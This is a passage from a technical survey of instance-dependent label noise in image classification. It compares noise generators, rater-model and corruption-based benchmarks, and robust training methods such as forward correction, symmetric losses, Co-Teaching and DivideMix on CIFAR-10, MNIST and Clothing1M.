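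This is an extreme form of hard-image noise. The selected images have a flip probability of 1, so their labels are always wrong, and the others have a flip probability of 0. Correct labels may still be in the majority, but only for a learner that groups selected images with unselected ones.

The generator needs only one training run, covers the whole training set and can produce any noise rate exactly. Every image with a wrong label at 20 percent noise has the same wrong label at 40 percent. Raising the noise rate adds images from further down the ranking, which are easier, so at high rates many of the mislabelled images are hard only compared with the rest. Because the ranking covers all classes together, classes that the network often confuses get more wrong labels than others. If an image was already mislabelled in the original dataset, the network will probably keep assigning it to its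 real class during training, so the generator may select it and replace the wrong label with the correct one.

### Labels from imperfect models

Gu and colleagues take wrong labels from the mistakes of trained classifiers. They split the training data into two roughly equal parts and use the clean labels of the first part to train a pool of classifiers, called rater models, that differ in architecture, number of training steps, learning rate and batch size. Each rater then labels every image in the second part with its top class. For the final dataset, they choose one rater at random for each image and keep that rater's label. Raters with less training or a weaker architecture produce noisier labels.

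The split reserves half the data for training, so a rater has never seen the correct answer for an image it labels, and its errors come from a lack of ability. Chen and colleagues objected to an earlier generator of this type, by Berthon and colleagues, because it leaves part of the dataset without noisy labels and its errors depend heavily on the small subset used to train the labeller. Both objections also apply to rater models, although their training subset is larger. These are drawbacks for a general-purpose benchmark, but a weak supervisor has the same properties.

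Having several raters changes the noise in a way that the noise rate does not reveal. *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* (2021) writes the noise with one error function per labeller: labeller $j$ assigns labels to image $x$ according to a distribution $h_j(x)$, and ordinary instance-dependent noise is the case of a single labeller. If experimenters pick one of $J$ raters at random, the label of $x$ follows the average

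$$\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J} h_j(x).$$

If ten raters each mislabel 20 percent of the images and their mistakes are unrelated, six or more of them will be wrong about the same image less than 1 percent of the time, so the most common label will nearly always be correct. If all ten give the same wrong answers on the same images, a fifth of the dataset will be mislabeled. Gu and colleagues measure agreement among raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 when raters always agree. Because alpha is computed without clean labels, it cannot distinguish shared knowledge from shared error, so ten raters who all make the same mistakes would still score 1.

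Real pools lie in between, since some pictures are hard for almost any classifier. The noise level affects how much the errors concentrate on those pictures. A pool with 13 percent errors consists of fairly good classifiers that mostly fail on difficult pictures. A pool that mislabels 52 percent of CIFAR-10 must be failing on many pictures that a better classifier would classify correctly.

Islam, Kristiadi and Milani built the CILN (corruption-induced label noise) benchmark by having good labellers label damaged images. For each setting, they choose a type of damage, such as fog, motion blur or low contrast, and a severity of 1, 3 or 5. They apply it to every image and give the damaged images to a pool of "voters". For CIFAR-10, the voters are four networks of very different design, including CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. Fifteen types of damage at three severities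 give 45 versions of CIFAR-10, each with 22,500 images, and noise rates range from 8.3 to 75.0 percent. Every entry contains the original image, the damaged one, the clean label and the voters' probabilities. Islam and colleagues draw a single noisy label from these probabilities by picking a voter at random.

The main attraction of the method is that the cause of each error is then largely known. An optional filter makes the cause clearer by keeping only images that all four voters classify correctly before the damage. With mild frost, this lowers the noise rate from 10.1 to 2.8 percent. The retained images can account for at most 2.8 of the original 10.1 points, so at least 72 percent of the errors under mild frost fell on images that some voter had already misclassified before the damage. At low severity, the benchmark therefore mostly contains ordinary rater noise. Under moderate Gaussian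 noise, which randomly disturbs every pixel, the filter lowers the noise rate only from 49.2 to 44.7 percent.

Stronger damage also pushes many classes towards the same wrong answer. Under moderate Gaussian noise, the share of images labelled "frog" rises by 22 percentage points, and only 24 percent of the images with that label are frogs. Islam and colleagues call such labels attractor classes and note that a different pool of voters could produce different ones. In Gu and colleagues' high-noise dataset, the largest such increase is 8 points, for "truck".

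Whether the errors fall on hard images depends on which version of each picture the learner receives. If it trains on damaged pictures, a grainy cat labelled "frog" is a mistake on a picture that is hard to recognise. Islam and colleagues also train on the original pictures with the labels of the damaged ones, so the learner sees a sharp cat labelled "frog". The error still depends on the image, because some cats are easier to recognise than others through the grain, but the training data no longer contains the grain that explains the mistake.

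### Measuring variation within a class

Islam and colleagues propose a number for how strongly noise depends on the image. For each image they take the distribution of its noisy labels, $\bar p_i$, and compare it with the average distribution $\bar p_k$ of its class $k$. The noise transition heterogeneity, or nth, is the mean squared distance between the two:

$$\text{nth} = \frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\bigl\lVert \bar p_i-\bar p_k\bigr\rVert^2.$$

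Under class-conditional noise, all images of a class have the same label distribution, so the nth is zero. In the earlier example, half the cat images are sharp, with 5 percent labelled "dog", and half are blurred, with 75 percent labelled "dog". The class average is 60 percent "cat" and 40 percent "dog". Every cat image deviates from it by 0.35 on both labels, so the nth is $0.35^2 + 0.35^2 = 0.245$.

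All 45 versions of CIFAR-10 have a positive nth, but any difference between two images of a class makes the number positive, so its size is more informative. Mild frost has an nth of 0.070 at 10.1 percent noise, and severe pixelation has 0.219 at 58.2 percent. The three datasets of Gu and colleagues have values of 0.088, 0.121 and 0.152 at noise rates of 10.8, 19.4 and 47.8 percent, about the same as corruption settings with similar rates. As damage becomes more severe, the nth often rises at first and later levels off or falls, because the voters begin to give the same answer for every image.

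The nth has two limitations. First, it rises with measurement error. If a researcher estimates each distribution from ten labels per image, even symmetric noise at 48 percent produces a value of about 0.07 by chance. Second, it does not depend on which images are difficult, so the 0.245 for the cats would be the same if the frequent errors fell on the sharp pictures. Random projections illustrate this second problem. Suppose every image has a flip rate of 0.4, all its flips go to one wrong class, and these classes are evenly spread among the images of each true class. The nth is then $\tfrac89 \times 0.4^2 \approx 0.14$, close to that of the high-noise rater dataset, although hard images are no more likely than easy ones to have a wrong label.

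### Distance to human labels

The other common standard is human judgement. CIFAR-10H, which Peterson and colleagues published in 2019, contains about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Each image therefore has a distribution of labels, such as 45 votes for "cat" and 5 for "dog". Gu and colleagues compare two such distributions by their total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, and average it over the images. If people call a picture a cat 90 percent of the time and a pool of raters does so 70 percent of the time, and both otherwise choose "dog", the distance for that picture is 0.2.

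Only about 4.8 percent of the human labels in CIFAR-10H are wrong, whereas the three rater pools have error rates of 13.0, 21.7 and 52.4 percent. To compare patterns of error at equal noise rates, Gu and colleagues increased the number of wrong human labels until the human error rate matched each pool's. For class-conditional noise, they used the raters' own transition matrix. The last row below follows from the definition and is not among their results.

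| Labels compared with rescaled human labels | 13.0% noise | 21.7% noise | 52.4% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | 0.207 | 0.335 | 0.787 |
| Class-conditional noise | 0.196 | 0.320 | 0.766 |
| Rater models | 0.180 | 0.301 | 0.742 |
| All labels correct | 0.130 | 0.217 | 0.524 |

The order is the same at every level. Because the class-conditional noise shares the raters' matrix, the table separates the effect of which classes are confused from the effect of which pictures are mislabeled. At the low level, confusing the right pairs of classes brings the labels 0.011 closer to people's, and putting the errors on the right pictures brings them another 0.016 closer. The choice of pictures also contributes slightly more than the choice of classes at the other two levels.

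Both effects are small. The distance to the human labels is 13 percent smaller for rater models than for symmetric noise at the low noise level, and 6 percent smaller at the high level. At the high level, the 95 percent confidence intervals for rater models and class-conditional noise overlap. Two sets of labels that each have 13 percent errors, and never err on the same image, have a distance of 0.26, so a distance of 0.180 leaves much of the human pattern unexplained. A dataset without any errors would be closer to the rescaled human labels than any of the three kinds of noise, so the measure can rank generators only when their noise rates are equal.

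The rescaled reference is also somewhat artificial. Rescaling multiplies wrong labels, so it cannot add any to a picture that all 50 people labelled correctly. To reach an average of 52.4 percent, it has to give mostly wrong labels to many pictures that only a few people mislabelled. The comparison at 13.0 percent is more trustworthy because it requires much less rescaling.

Islam and colleagues report considerably smaller distances for their corrupted images and conclude that these can come closer to human uncertainty than rater models do. Some of the settings they set side by side are these:

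| Labels | Noise rate | Reported distance | Distance minus noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater models, low noise | 10.8% | 0.180 | 0.072 |
| Mild frost | 10.1% | 0.133 | 0.032 |
| Rater models, medium noise | 19.4% | 0.301 | 0.107 |
| Moderate snow | 19.4% | 0.227 | 0.033 |
| Rater models, high noise | 47.8% | 0.742 | 0.264 |
| Severe loss of contrast | 47.3% | 0.486 | 0.013 |

The values for rater models are identical to those of Gu and colleagues, down to the confidence intervals. Gu and colleagues measured them against rescaled human labels, but Islam and colleagues describe no rescaling. The mean distance between two sets of labels cannot exceed the sum of their error rates, because the sets differ on any image only to the extent that one of them is wrong. The original CIFAR-10H has an error rate of 4.8 percent, so the noisiest rater pool could be at most 0.572 away from it. The reported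 distance of 0.742 is possible only because the human labels used in the comparison had many more errors.

The corrupted images, by contrast, have distances just above their noise rates, as would be expected if their labels were compared with the original human labels, which are nearly all correct. If so, the two sets of numbers have different references, and most of the apparent advantage at high noise disappears, because 0.486 should be compared with a value below 0.572. An almost clean reference would also explain why Islam and colleagues find the mildest corruptions the most human, since the labels with the fewest errors would be closest to it. Their claim may still be correct, but testing it would require scoring both benchmarks against the same human labels at the same noise rate. They also caution that CIFAR-10H does not show how people would label severely damaged pictures.

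### A test on natural errors

Label-noise generators that depend on the image are worth using only if real label errors also depend on it. Wei and colleagues found this dependence in labels from paid workers. Chen and colleagues looked for it in Clothing1M, whose labels come from the text that online shops put next to their pictures.

Their test uses the fact that class-conditional errors are unpredictable. If 40 percent of cats carry the label "dog" and the picture has no influence on which ones, a classifier that predicts the noisy labels of new cats can do no better than to answer "cat" every time, and it will disagree with 40 percent of the labels. In general, if $w_i$ is the share of images in class $i$, the expected disagreement with noisy labels on new images is at least

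$$1-\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i \max_j T_{ij}.$$

Image-dependent noise has no such limit. In the example of the sharp and blurred cats, a classifier that answers "cat" for the sharp ones and "dog" for the blurred ones disagrees with only 15 percent of the labels.

For Clothing1M, Chen and colleagues calculated a lower limit of 0.3817 on the disagreement between a classifier's predictions and the noisy labels. They used the transition matrix from the paper that introduced the dataset and estimated the class shares from 14,000 images with checked labels. They then trained a 50-layer ResNet on the noisy labels of 500,000 random images. On the remaining images, the disagreement was 0.1605. By a standard inequality, the probability of falling short of the limit by $\varepsilon$ on $m$ images is at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$, which is less than $10^{-21250}$ for half a million images and a shortfall of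 0.2212. Song and colleagues cite the result as confirmation that label noise depends on the instance.

That tiny probability accounts only for the random choice of validation images. It assumes that the matrix is exact and that the two halves of the data are independent, and either assumption could be wrong. For the limit to drop to 0.1605, the most common label in each class would have to cover 84 percent of the images on average instead of 62 percent. The matrix would be off by that much only if the images used to estimate it were far noisier than the whole dataset.

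Duplicates are another possible explanation. Shops reuse product photographs, often with the same text. If a picture appears in both halves with the same wrong label, a network that memorised it in training will reproduce the error in validation, even if the error was originally random. Chen and colleagues describe a random split and do not mention removing duplicates. But to explain the whole gap, about 58 percent of the validation images would need a copy with the same label in the training half. If the matrix was poorly estimated and the true limit were 0.25, 36 percent would be enough. Both figures seem high for a collection of a million pictures, so some dependence on the image is the more likely explanation, though it is much less certain than the published probability suggests. A split by shop, which keeps each seller's pictures in the same half, would be a stricter test.

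Even a stricter test would not show which images have the wrong labels. If a seller files every cardigan under "sweater", a network can learn these errors from the style of the photographs, even though the cardigans may be easy to recognise. The low disagreement on Clothing1M is therefore evidence that the errors are systematic, but not that they concentrate on hard images.

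## How noise-robust training works and where hard-image errors break it

Methods for training on noisy labels work without clean labels, so they have to assume something about how the errors arise. Loss correction assumes that all images of a class share the same flip rates. Robust losses assume that errors cancel across the wrong classes, and small-loss selection assumes that networks are slow to fit wrong labels. Systematic errors on hard images can violate all these assumptions, although some methods tolerate such errors better in experiments than the theory suggests.

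### Correcting the loss with one matrix

A classifier gives image $x$ a probability $\hat p_k(x)$ for each class $k$. Training lowers a loss, which measures how badly these probabilities match the labels. The usual loss is cross-entropy, $-\log \hat p_j(x)$ for an image labelled $j$. If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.01 for "ship", the loss is 0.1 when the label is "cat" and 4.6 when it is "ship".

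Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, insert the transition matrix $T$ between the network's predictions and the noisy labels. Their forward correction uses the loss

$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{K} T_{ij}\,\hat p_i(x).$$

The sum is the probability that the image receives label $j$ if the network's probabilities for the clean label are right. Suppose 60 percent of cats are labeled "dog" and dogs keep their labels. A network trained without the correction predicts "dog" for every cat. With the correction, the expected loss for a cat is lowest when $0.4\,\hat p_{\text{cat}} = 0.4$, so $\hat p_{\text{cat}} = 1$. Training with a known matrix can therefore recover the correct label even when most of a class's labels are wrong.

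Patrini and colleagues also propose a backward correction, which multiplies the vector of losses by $T^{-1}$. With two classes and 40 percent of each class's labels flipped to the other, an image labelled "cat" gets three times the loss for "cat" minus twice the loss for "dog". On average this equals the loss under clean labels, but the large weights magnify chance variation. Forward correction did better in their experiments.

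$T$ is usually unknown. Patrini and colleagues estimate it from images that certainly belong to one class, since the probability that an unmistakable cat is labelled "dog" is the entry of $T$ for that flip. They take this probability from a network trained on the noisy labels. They found that estimating $T$ was the main obstacle to near-perfect robustness. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) compared several methods on CIFAR-10 in *Co-teaching*, and forward correction was the best of them at 20 percent symmetric noise, with 84.6 percent accuracy. When 45 percent of each class received the label of the next class in the list, its accuracy fell to 6.6 percent, against 49.5 percent for plain training. On MNIST it fell to 0.2 percent. One would expect accuracy so far below guessing if the estimated matrix confused the correct label with its neighbour.

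Hard-image noise causes a different problem, because no single matrix is right for every image. In the earlier example, 5 percent of sharp cats and 75 percent of blurred cats are labelled "dog". If dogs keep their labels, the average matrix gives a flip rate of 40 percent for cats. Blurred cats are labelled "cat" a quarter of the time, so the corrected network converges to $0.6\,\hat p_{\text{cat}} = 0.25$ for them. This gives $\hat p_{\text{cat}}$ of about 0.42, and the network still predicts "dog". The estimation procedure makes the result worse because it estimates the flip rate from the clearest cats, where it is only 5 percent. The corrected probability for blurred cats is then 0.26, almost the same as the 0.25 without correction.

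### Losses under which errors cancel

Robust losses need no matrix. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss $L$ symmetric if its values for all $K$ possible labels of an image add up to a constant, whatever the network predicts:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} L(\hat p(x), j) = C.$$

Mean absolute error (MAE) is a symmetric loss, meaning that its sum over all $K$ labels is constant. It equals $2 - 2\hat p_j(x)$ for label $j$, so the sum is always $2K-2$. The corresponding sum for cross-entropy has no upper limit.

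The condition makes the wrong labels cancel. Under symmetric noise with flip rate $\delta$, the expected loss on an image with clean label $y$ is

$$(1-\delta)L_y + \frac{\delta}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq y}L_j = \left(1-\frac{\delta K}{K-1}\right)L_y + \frac{\delta C}{K-1}.$$

The last term does not depend on the network, so as long as the factor in brackets is positive, the network that minimises the loss on noisy labels also minimises it on clean labels. Symmetric noise shrinks the lead of the correct label by this same factor.

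Ghosh and colleagues extend the guarantee to some instance-dependent noise, where the flip rate varies from image to image. The rate must stay below $(K-1)/K$ for every image, flips must spread evenly over the wrong classes, and some network must achieve zero loss on clean labels. With ten classes, blurred cats could then have wrong labels 80 percent of the time without changing which network is best. If no network achieves zero clean loss, the guarantee is weaker: with ten classes and a highest flip rate of 80 percent, the network that minimizes the noisy loss can have a clean loss up to nine times the lowest achievable.

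A trained supervisor satisfies neither of the first two conditions, because it normally repeats the same wrong label on an image it misjudges. Expected MAE is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the most common noisy label, so a network that can recognise the blurred cats should learn to call them dogs with complete confidence. Cross-entropy would at least give "cat" a probability of 0.25.

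Training with MAE is also slow when the network gives a label a low probability $\hat p_j$. The gradient at the network's output is then about $2\hat p_j$ times as large as under cross-entropy, or a fiftieth of the size if $\hat p_j$ is 0.01. This protects the network against implausible wrong labels, but a correct label on a hard picture may get an equally low probability. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) notes that symmetric losses usually underfit, and proposes a broader family that is easier to optimise.

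*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general way to make a loss symmetric, and one of its new losses interpolates smoothly between MAE and a simpler symmetric loss. The experiments include natural label errors, but the guarantee behind the symmetry condition is for uniform noise. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* notes that designers of robust losses commonly assume that all examples of a class come from the same distribution, an assumption that hard-image noise undermines.

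### Choosing labels by their loss

Networks can eventually fit almost any labels, but they fit some sooner than others. Han and colleagues build on a 2017 finding by Arpit and colleagues that networks learn simple, general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels. Thousands of cat images labelled "cat" share features, so fitting one also lowers the loss on the others. To fit a cat image randomly labelled "ship", the network has to use details peculiar to that image, which takes many more passes through the data.

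This memorisation effect makes test accuracy rise at first and then fall. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) reports results for a plain network trained on CIFAR-10 with a nominal 50 percent symmetric noise, which makes about 45 percent of the labels wrong. Test accuracy peaked at 79.4 percent but averaged 57.9 percent over the last ten epochs. At a nominal 80 percent noise, it fell from a peak of 62.9 percent to a final average of 26.1 percent.

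Before the fall, wrong labels tend to have high losses, so a method can discard the labels with the highest losses and keep the rest. Co-Teaching does this with two networks that start from different random weights. For each batch of 128 images, each network computes the loss on every image and selects those with the smallest losses. The networks then swap selections, and each one takes a training step on the images that the other selected. In pass $t$, the share of the batch that they keep is

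$$R(t) = 1 - \varepsilon\min\left(\frac{t}{10},\,1\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the noise rate. At 50 percent noise they keep 96 of the 128 images in the fifth pass and 64 from the tenth pass on, so selection becomes strict before the networks have had time to memorise much.

The swap is meant to stop errors from reinforcing themselves. If a network selected its own training images and accepted a mislabeled one, training would lower that image's loss, and the network would probably select it again. A second network that has learned slightly different things may reject the image. This works only if the two networks make different mistakes, and a systematic error in the labels is likely to mislead both.

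On CIFAR-10 with 50 percent symmetric noise, Co-Teaching raised accuracy from 48.9 to 74.0 percent. With 45 percent of each class relabeled as the next class, accuracy rose from 49.5 to 72.6 percent. Han and colleagues gave the method the true noise rate, and its accuracy depends a good deal on this setting. On MNIST with 50 percent symmetric noise, accuracy was 91.3 percent with the true rate, 75.9 percent when the method assumed half the true rate, and 98.6 percent when it assumed 1.25 times the true rate.

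DivideMix, the method of Li and colleagues, discards suspicious labels but keeps their pictures. On CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

1. Two networks train on all the labels for ten passes, as a warm-up.
2. Before each later pass, the method fits two bell curves to the losses of all training images under each network. The probability that an image's loss belongs to the lower curve is its clean probability $w$. Images with $w$ of at least 0.5 normally keep their labels, and the rest become unlabelled. Each network trains on the division that comes from the other network's losses.
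3. For an image that keeps its label, the method blends the label with the network's own prediction, giving weight $w$ to the label and $1-w$ to the prediction. An image with a "cat" label, a $w$ of 0.7 and a predicted "dog" probability of 0.8 thus has a "dog" share of 0.24 in its new target.
4. For an unlabelled image, the target is the average prediction of both networks over several altered copies of the picture. The method then sharpens both kinds of target, which increases the share of the leading class.
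5. The networks train on blends of two images and their targets. An extra penalty discourages them from assigning most images to the same class.

DivideMix reached a best accuracy of 96.1 percent on CIFAR-10 with a nominal 20 percent symmetric noise, compared with 86.8 percent for plain training. On Clothing1M, where the label errors are natural and at least partly systematic, it reached 74.8 percent, compared with 69.2 percent for plain training.

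Li and colleagues had already found that the loss signal can fail under class-conditional noise. When they flipped 40 percent of labels to similar classes, the networks fitted the wrong labels during the warm-up and most losses shrank to nearly zero, so the two bell curves could no longer separate right from wrong labels. Penalizing confident predictions during the warm-up spread the losses out again, and DivideMix reached 93.4 percent accuracy. The blending in step 3 matters more when many wrong labels pass the selection. Removing it lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, to 87.7 percent, on this noise, but by only 0.1 points at 20 percent symmetric noise.

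On hard images, a wrong label can have a lower loss than the correct one. Suppose a partly trained network gives a blurred image of a cat a probability of 0.65 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat". The loss is 0.43 for the wrong label "dog" and 1.2 for the correct label "cat", so small-loss selection would favor the wrong label.

### Training curves under hard-image noise

Chen and colleagues compared how networks fit uniform noise and the hard-image noise from their generator, at equal noise rates on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training accuracy, which counts agreement with the noisy labels, was higher under hard-image noise, so the networks fitted these labels more easily. Test accuracy peaked lower and fell less from its peak to the end of training. On MNIST, it started to fall very early in training.

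Chen and colleagues also measured the share of images whose predicted class would change if the image were altered slightly. This share grew during training under both kinds of noise, as it does when a network moves from simple patterns to more complicated ones, but it stayed lower under hard-image noise. They conclude that the memorisation effect still exists but is weaker. Stopping training early therefore helps less, because the network has already learned some of the errors when its accuracy peaks.

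Part of this result may come from the choice of label generator. Chen and colleagues used the same network design to generate the labels and to learn from them, which should make the errors easy to fit. The errors of a supervisor with a different design might be harder to fit.

In networks trained with 20 percent hard-image noise, the predicted probability of an image's correct class often rose high, with large swings, before the network settled on the wrong label. This happened at different times for different images, so no single stopping point suits all of them.

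### What perfect selection would leave out

Even if a method identified every wrong label, discarding those images would not restore the original dataset. For example, if 5 percent of 500 sharp cat images and 75 percent of 500 blurred ones are labelled "dog", discarding the mislabelled images leaves 475 sharp cats and 125 blurred ones. The blurred share falls from 50 to 21 percent. Class-conditional noise at the same overall rate of 40 percent would leave about 300 of each.

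Weighting the remaining images could compensate, but each blurred cat would have to count about four times, and the experimenter would need to know the flip rate for each kind of image. Weights also cannot replace missing images. Chen and colleagues study noise in which every image above a difficulty cut-off has a wrong label, so the correctly labelled images include none of the hardest ones. They show that selection can then fail even in theory, because the selected images no longer cover the range of the original ones.

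How much this reduces accuracy depends on how well a network can apply what it learns from sharp cats to blurred ones. DivideMix has some advantage because it continues to train on the rejected pictures, using guessed labels. However, those guesses come from networks that have seen few correctly labelled hard images.

Chen and colleagues tested methods of all three kinds on their noise. The table gives accuracy in percent at the end of training. Generalized cross-entropy is a robust loss that lies between MAE and ordinary cross-entropy. SEAL is their own method.

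| Method | MNIST, 20% noise | MNIST, 40% noise | CIFAR-10, 20% noise | CIFAR-10, 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 85.6 | 65.8 | 86.3 | 75.7 |
| Forward correction | 85.4 | 68.3 | 86.4 | 71.1 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 86.7 | 69.8 | 86.4 | 76.7 |
| Co-Teaching | 91.1 | 79.3 | 87.3 | 78.7 |
| SEAL | 93.6 | 80.7 | 87.8 | 83.0 |

Forward correction does no better than plain training on CIFAR-10 at 20 percent noise and loses more than four points at 40 percent, as expected of a method that uses one matrix for all images. The robust loss makes little difference on CIFAR-10. Co-Teaching improves on plain training in every column, even though the wrong labels it has to reject are on the hardest images, so the memorisation effect is apparently still strong enough to help, though weaker.

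### When many classes receive the same wrong label

Islam and colleagues found a case where small-loss selection does considerable harm. They compared plain training, Co-Teaching and DivideMix on Gu and colleagues' rater-model labels and on labels from damaged images. All networks in the table trained on the undamaged originals, and the accuracies are averages over three runs.

| Source of labels | Noise rate | Plain training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
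|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater models, low noise | 10.8% | 84.4 | 85.6 | 69.2 |
| Mild frost | 10.1% | 85.0 | 86.8 | 71.9 |
| Rater models, medium noise | 19.4% | 79.1 | 82.3 | 68.8 |
| Moderate snow | 19.4% | 78.9 | 84.3 | 67.6 |
| Rater models, high noise | 47.8% | 63.3 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| Severe loss of contrast | 47.3% | 59.1 | 42.8 | 45.2 |
| Moderate Gaussian noise | 49.2% | 60.6 | 44.9 | 45.8 |

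At low and medium noise, Co-Teaching beats plain training whether the labels come from the rater models or the damaged images. At high noise, it beats plain training by 2.5 points with the rater models but trails it by about 16 points with the damaged images. In the latter case, its accuracy is below the share of correct labels in its training data, which is 52.7 percent for the loss of contrast and 50.8 percent for the Gaussian noise. Both sources produce instance-dependent noise with similar variation within classes, with an nth of 0.152 for the rater models and 0.140 and 0.171 for the two kinds of damage. Neither the noise rate nor this measure of instance dependence explains the difference.

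Islam and colleagues attribute it to attractor classes. Severe loss of contrast raises the share of images labelled "cat" by 19 percentage points, and only 26 percent of the images with that label are cats. Under the Gaussian noise, the inflated label is "frog". If each class makes up a tenth of the images, "frog" accounts for about 32 percent of all labels and about half of all wrong labels. In the rater-model data, the most inflated label, "truck", accounts for slightly less than a quarter of the errors.

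A label this common is easy to fit. A network that had learned only how frequent each label is would give every picture a probability of 0.32 for "frog" and about 0.076 for each other class. Any image labelled "frog" would then have a loss of 1.1, while a correctly labelled cat would have a loss of 2.6. Selecting small losses would keep the wrong "frog" labels and discard correct labels from other classes, making "frog" still more common in the training data. Co-Teaching discards few labels in the first passes, and by the time it discards more, the network has learned more than label frequencies. But the same bias could persist in a weaker form.

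Plain training avoids this problem because it never discards a label. By the same arithmetic, about 48 percent of the images in the other nine classes still have their correct label on average, and about 27 percent are labelled "frog". The correct label is therefore still the most common one in a typical class, which fits with plain training reaching 60.6 percent.

Islam and colleagues also argue that wrong labels become easy to fit because they match the damaged picture. That can't be the whole explanation, since the networks in the table were trained on the original pictures. Under Gaussian noise, Co-Teaching reached 44.9 percent when trained on the original pictures and 44.7 percent when trained on the damaged ones. The match between label and picture may matter more under severe loss of contrast, where training on the damaged pictures lowered Co-Teaching from 42.8 to 22.1 percent but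 plain training only from 59.1 to 51.4 percent.

Co-Teaching can fail even when the original images are easy. When Islam and colleagues kept only images that all four voters had classified correctly before the damage, Co-Teaching reached only 46.4 percent under the Gaussian noise, against 58.7 percent for plain training. The experiment is better evidence about errors that converge on one label than about errors on hard images. This fits with the tests by Chen and colleagues, where Co-Teaching succeeded when each mislabelled image received the wrong class most plausible for that image. A run that selected the same share of images under each label would help show how much of the shortfall comes from the inflated label.

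The DivideMix results call for more caution. DivideMix scores about 13 to 15 points below plain training even at the lowest noise rates, where Co-Teaching works well. With rater-model labels at 19.4 percent noise, it reached 68.8 percent, 27 points less than Li and colleagues reported at a similar rate of symmetric noise. Plain training differs by only about 8 points between the two studies. Li and colleagues trained on 50,000 images for 300 passes and used a small validation set to tune the weight given to unlabelled images in each experiment. The corruption datasets are less than half that size, and Islam and colleagues describe no such tuning. Poor settings are a more likely reason for the low-noise results than the structure of the errors, and may also have contributed to the high-noise results.

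The same doubt applies, less strongly, to Co-Teaching. It does well at low and medium noise, so the implementation seems sound, but its results depend on the assumed noise rate, which Islam and colleagues do not report. A wrong rate could explain the gap at high noise only if it affected training on the damaged-image labels much more than training on the rater labels.

### Assumptions that replace the old ones

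Methods designed for instance-dependent noise need another source of information about the correct labels. SEAL uses the changes in a network's predictions during training. Chen and colleagues train a network on the noisy labels, average its predictions for each image throughout training, and use the averages as labels for a new network. If an image labelled "dog" has a "cat" probability of 0.7 in the first seven of ten passes through the data and 0.05 in the last three, the averaged label gives "cat" a probability of 0.505. They repeat the procedure three times on CIFAR-10 and ten times on MNIST.

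SEAL assumes that the network favours the correct class for much of training, rather than that one matrix fits a whole class. If a network never gives a blurred cat much probability for "cat", averaging its predictions cannot recover the label. The synthetic benchmark may also suit SEAL unusually well, because its generator and SEAL both average predictions from the same type of network. On Clothing1M, SEAL raised accuracy only from 69.1 percent with plain training to 70.6 percent.

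Other methods keep the transition matrix but let it vary between images. Xia and colleagues assume that label flips depend on the parts of an image, which lets them estimate a matrix for each part. Song and colleagues describe a method that estimates an image-dependent matrix from "distilled" examples, whose best label it can infer with some confidence. Hard images are likely to be under-represented among them, so the method has to extrapolate from easier images to harder ones.

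Some recent methods add another labeller. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels*, combine two small language models with a large one for text classification. They observed that the losses on correct and wrong labels grow more alike as training proceeds, so they supplement the usual fixed threshold with one that changes with each model's confidence. When both small models have fitted a label but its loss suggests it is wrong, the large model relabels the text, guided by similar examples with apparently correct labels. The small models then train on the new labels with a robust loss, because the large model also makes mistakes.

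The method assumes that the large model is right often enough where the original labels are wrong. Yuan and colleagues tested it on text, so its value for hard images is unknown. For images, the 2026 X-ray method of Zhu, Zhang and Ren relies on experts instead. Both approaches require a labeller who is better than the original on difficult cases, but no such labeller exists when the weak supervisor stands in for the best available judge.

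## Accuracy compared at equal noise rates

Experiments that hold the noise rate fixed and change only which images have wrong labels have conflicting results on which errors lower accuracy more. On tasks with two classes, the mistakes of imperfect classifiers lowered accuracy more than random flips, but on a task with a hundred classes, random flips lowered it far more under plain training. Most of the direct comparisons date from 2020 and 2021. They differ in dataset, network, and whether the researchers measured accuracy at its peak or at the end of training. These differences seem to explain part of the conflict.

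### Hard-image noise with ten classes

Chen and colleagues trained a four-layer network on MNIST for 50 passes through the data and a Wide ResNet (a 28-layer network with unusually many filters per layer) on CIFAR-10 for 150 passes, both from scratch. As hard-image noise rose from 10 to 40 percent, the accuracy of plain training fell from 94.1 to 65.8 percent on MNIST and from 91.3 to 75.7 percent on CIFAR-10.

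The MNIST losses are large for such an easy dataset. If the network had repeated the generator's mistakes on new digits as often as on the training digits, its test error would have been close to the noise rate. At 40 percent noise the test error was 34.2 percent, so most of the mistakes carried over. By contrast, the briefly trained networks of Priebe and colleagues lost little accuracy on MNIST until symmetric noise approached 90 percent. On CIFAR-10, the test error at 40 percent hard-image noise was 24.3 percent, and the network would have made some of those errors even with clean labels.

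In the training curves of Chen and colleagues, accuracy peaked lower under hard-image noise than under uniform noise but then fell less, so it is unclear which kind does more harm by the end of training. Uniform noise may do more. With about 45 percent random errors on CIFAR-10, the plain network of Li and colleagues ended at 57.9 percent accuracy, 18 points below the Wide ResNet at 40 percent hard-image noise. The networks and noise rates differ, but those differences alone probably don't explain a gap that large.

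### Labels from imperfect classifiers

Gu and colleagues made the most systematic comparison in 2021. They used two two-class tasks, PatchCamelyon (microscope images of lymph node tissue) and Cats vs Dogs, plus CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each task had three sets of rater-model labels with different noise rates, and each set was paired with a set of randomly flipped labels at the same rate. They trained a ResNet-50 on every set with five methods, but do not state whether these networks were pretrained.

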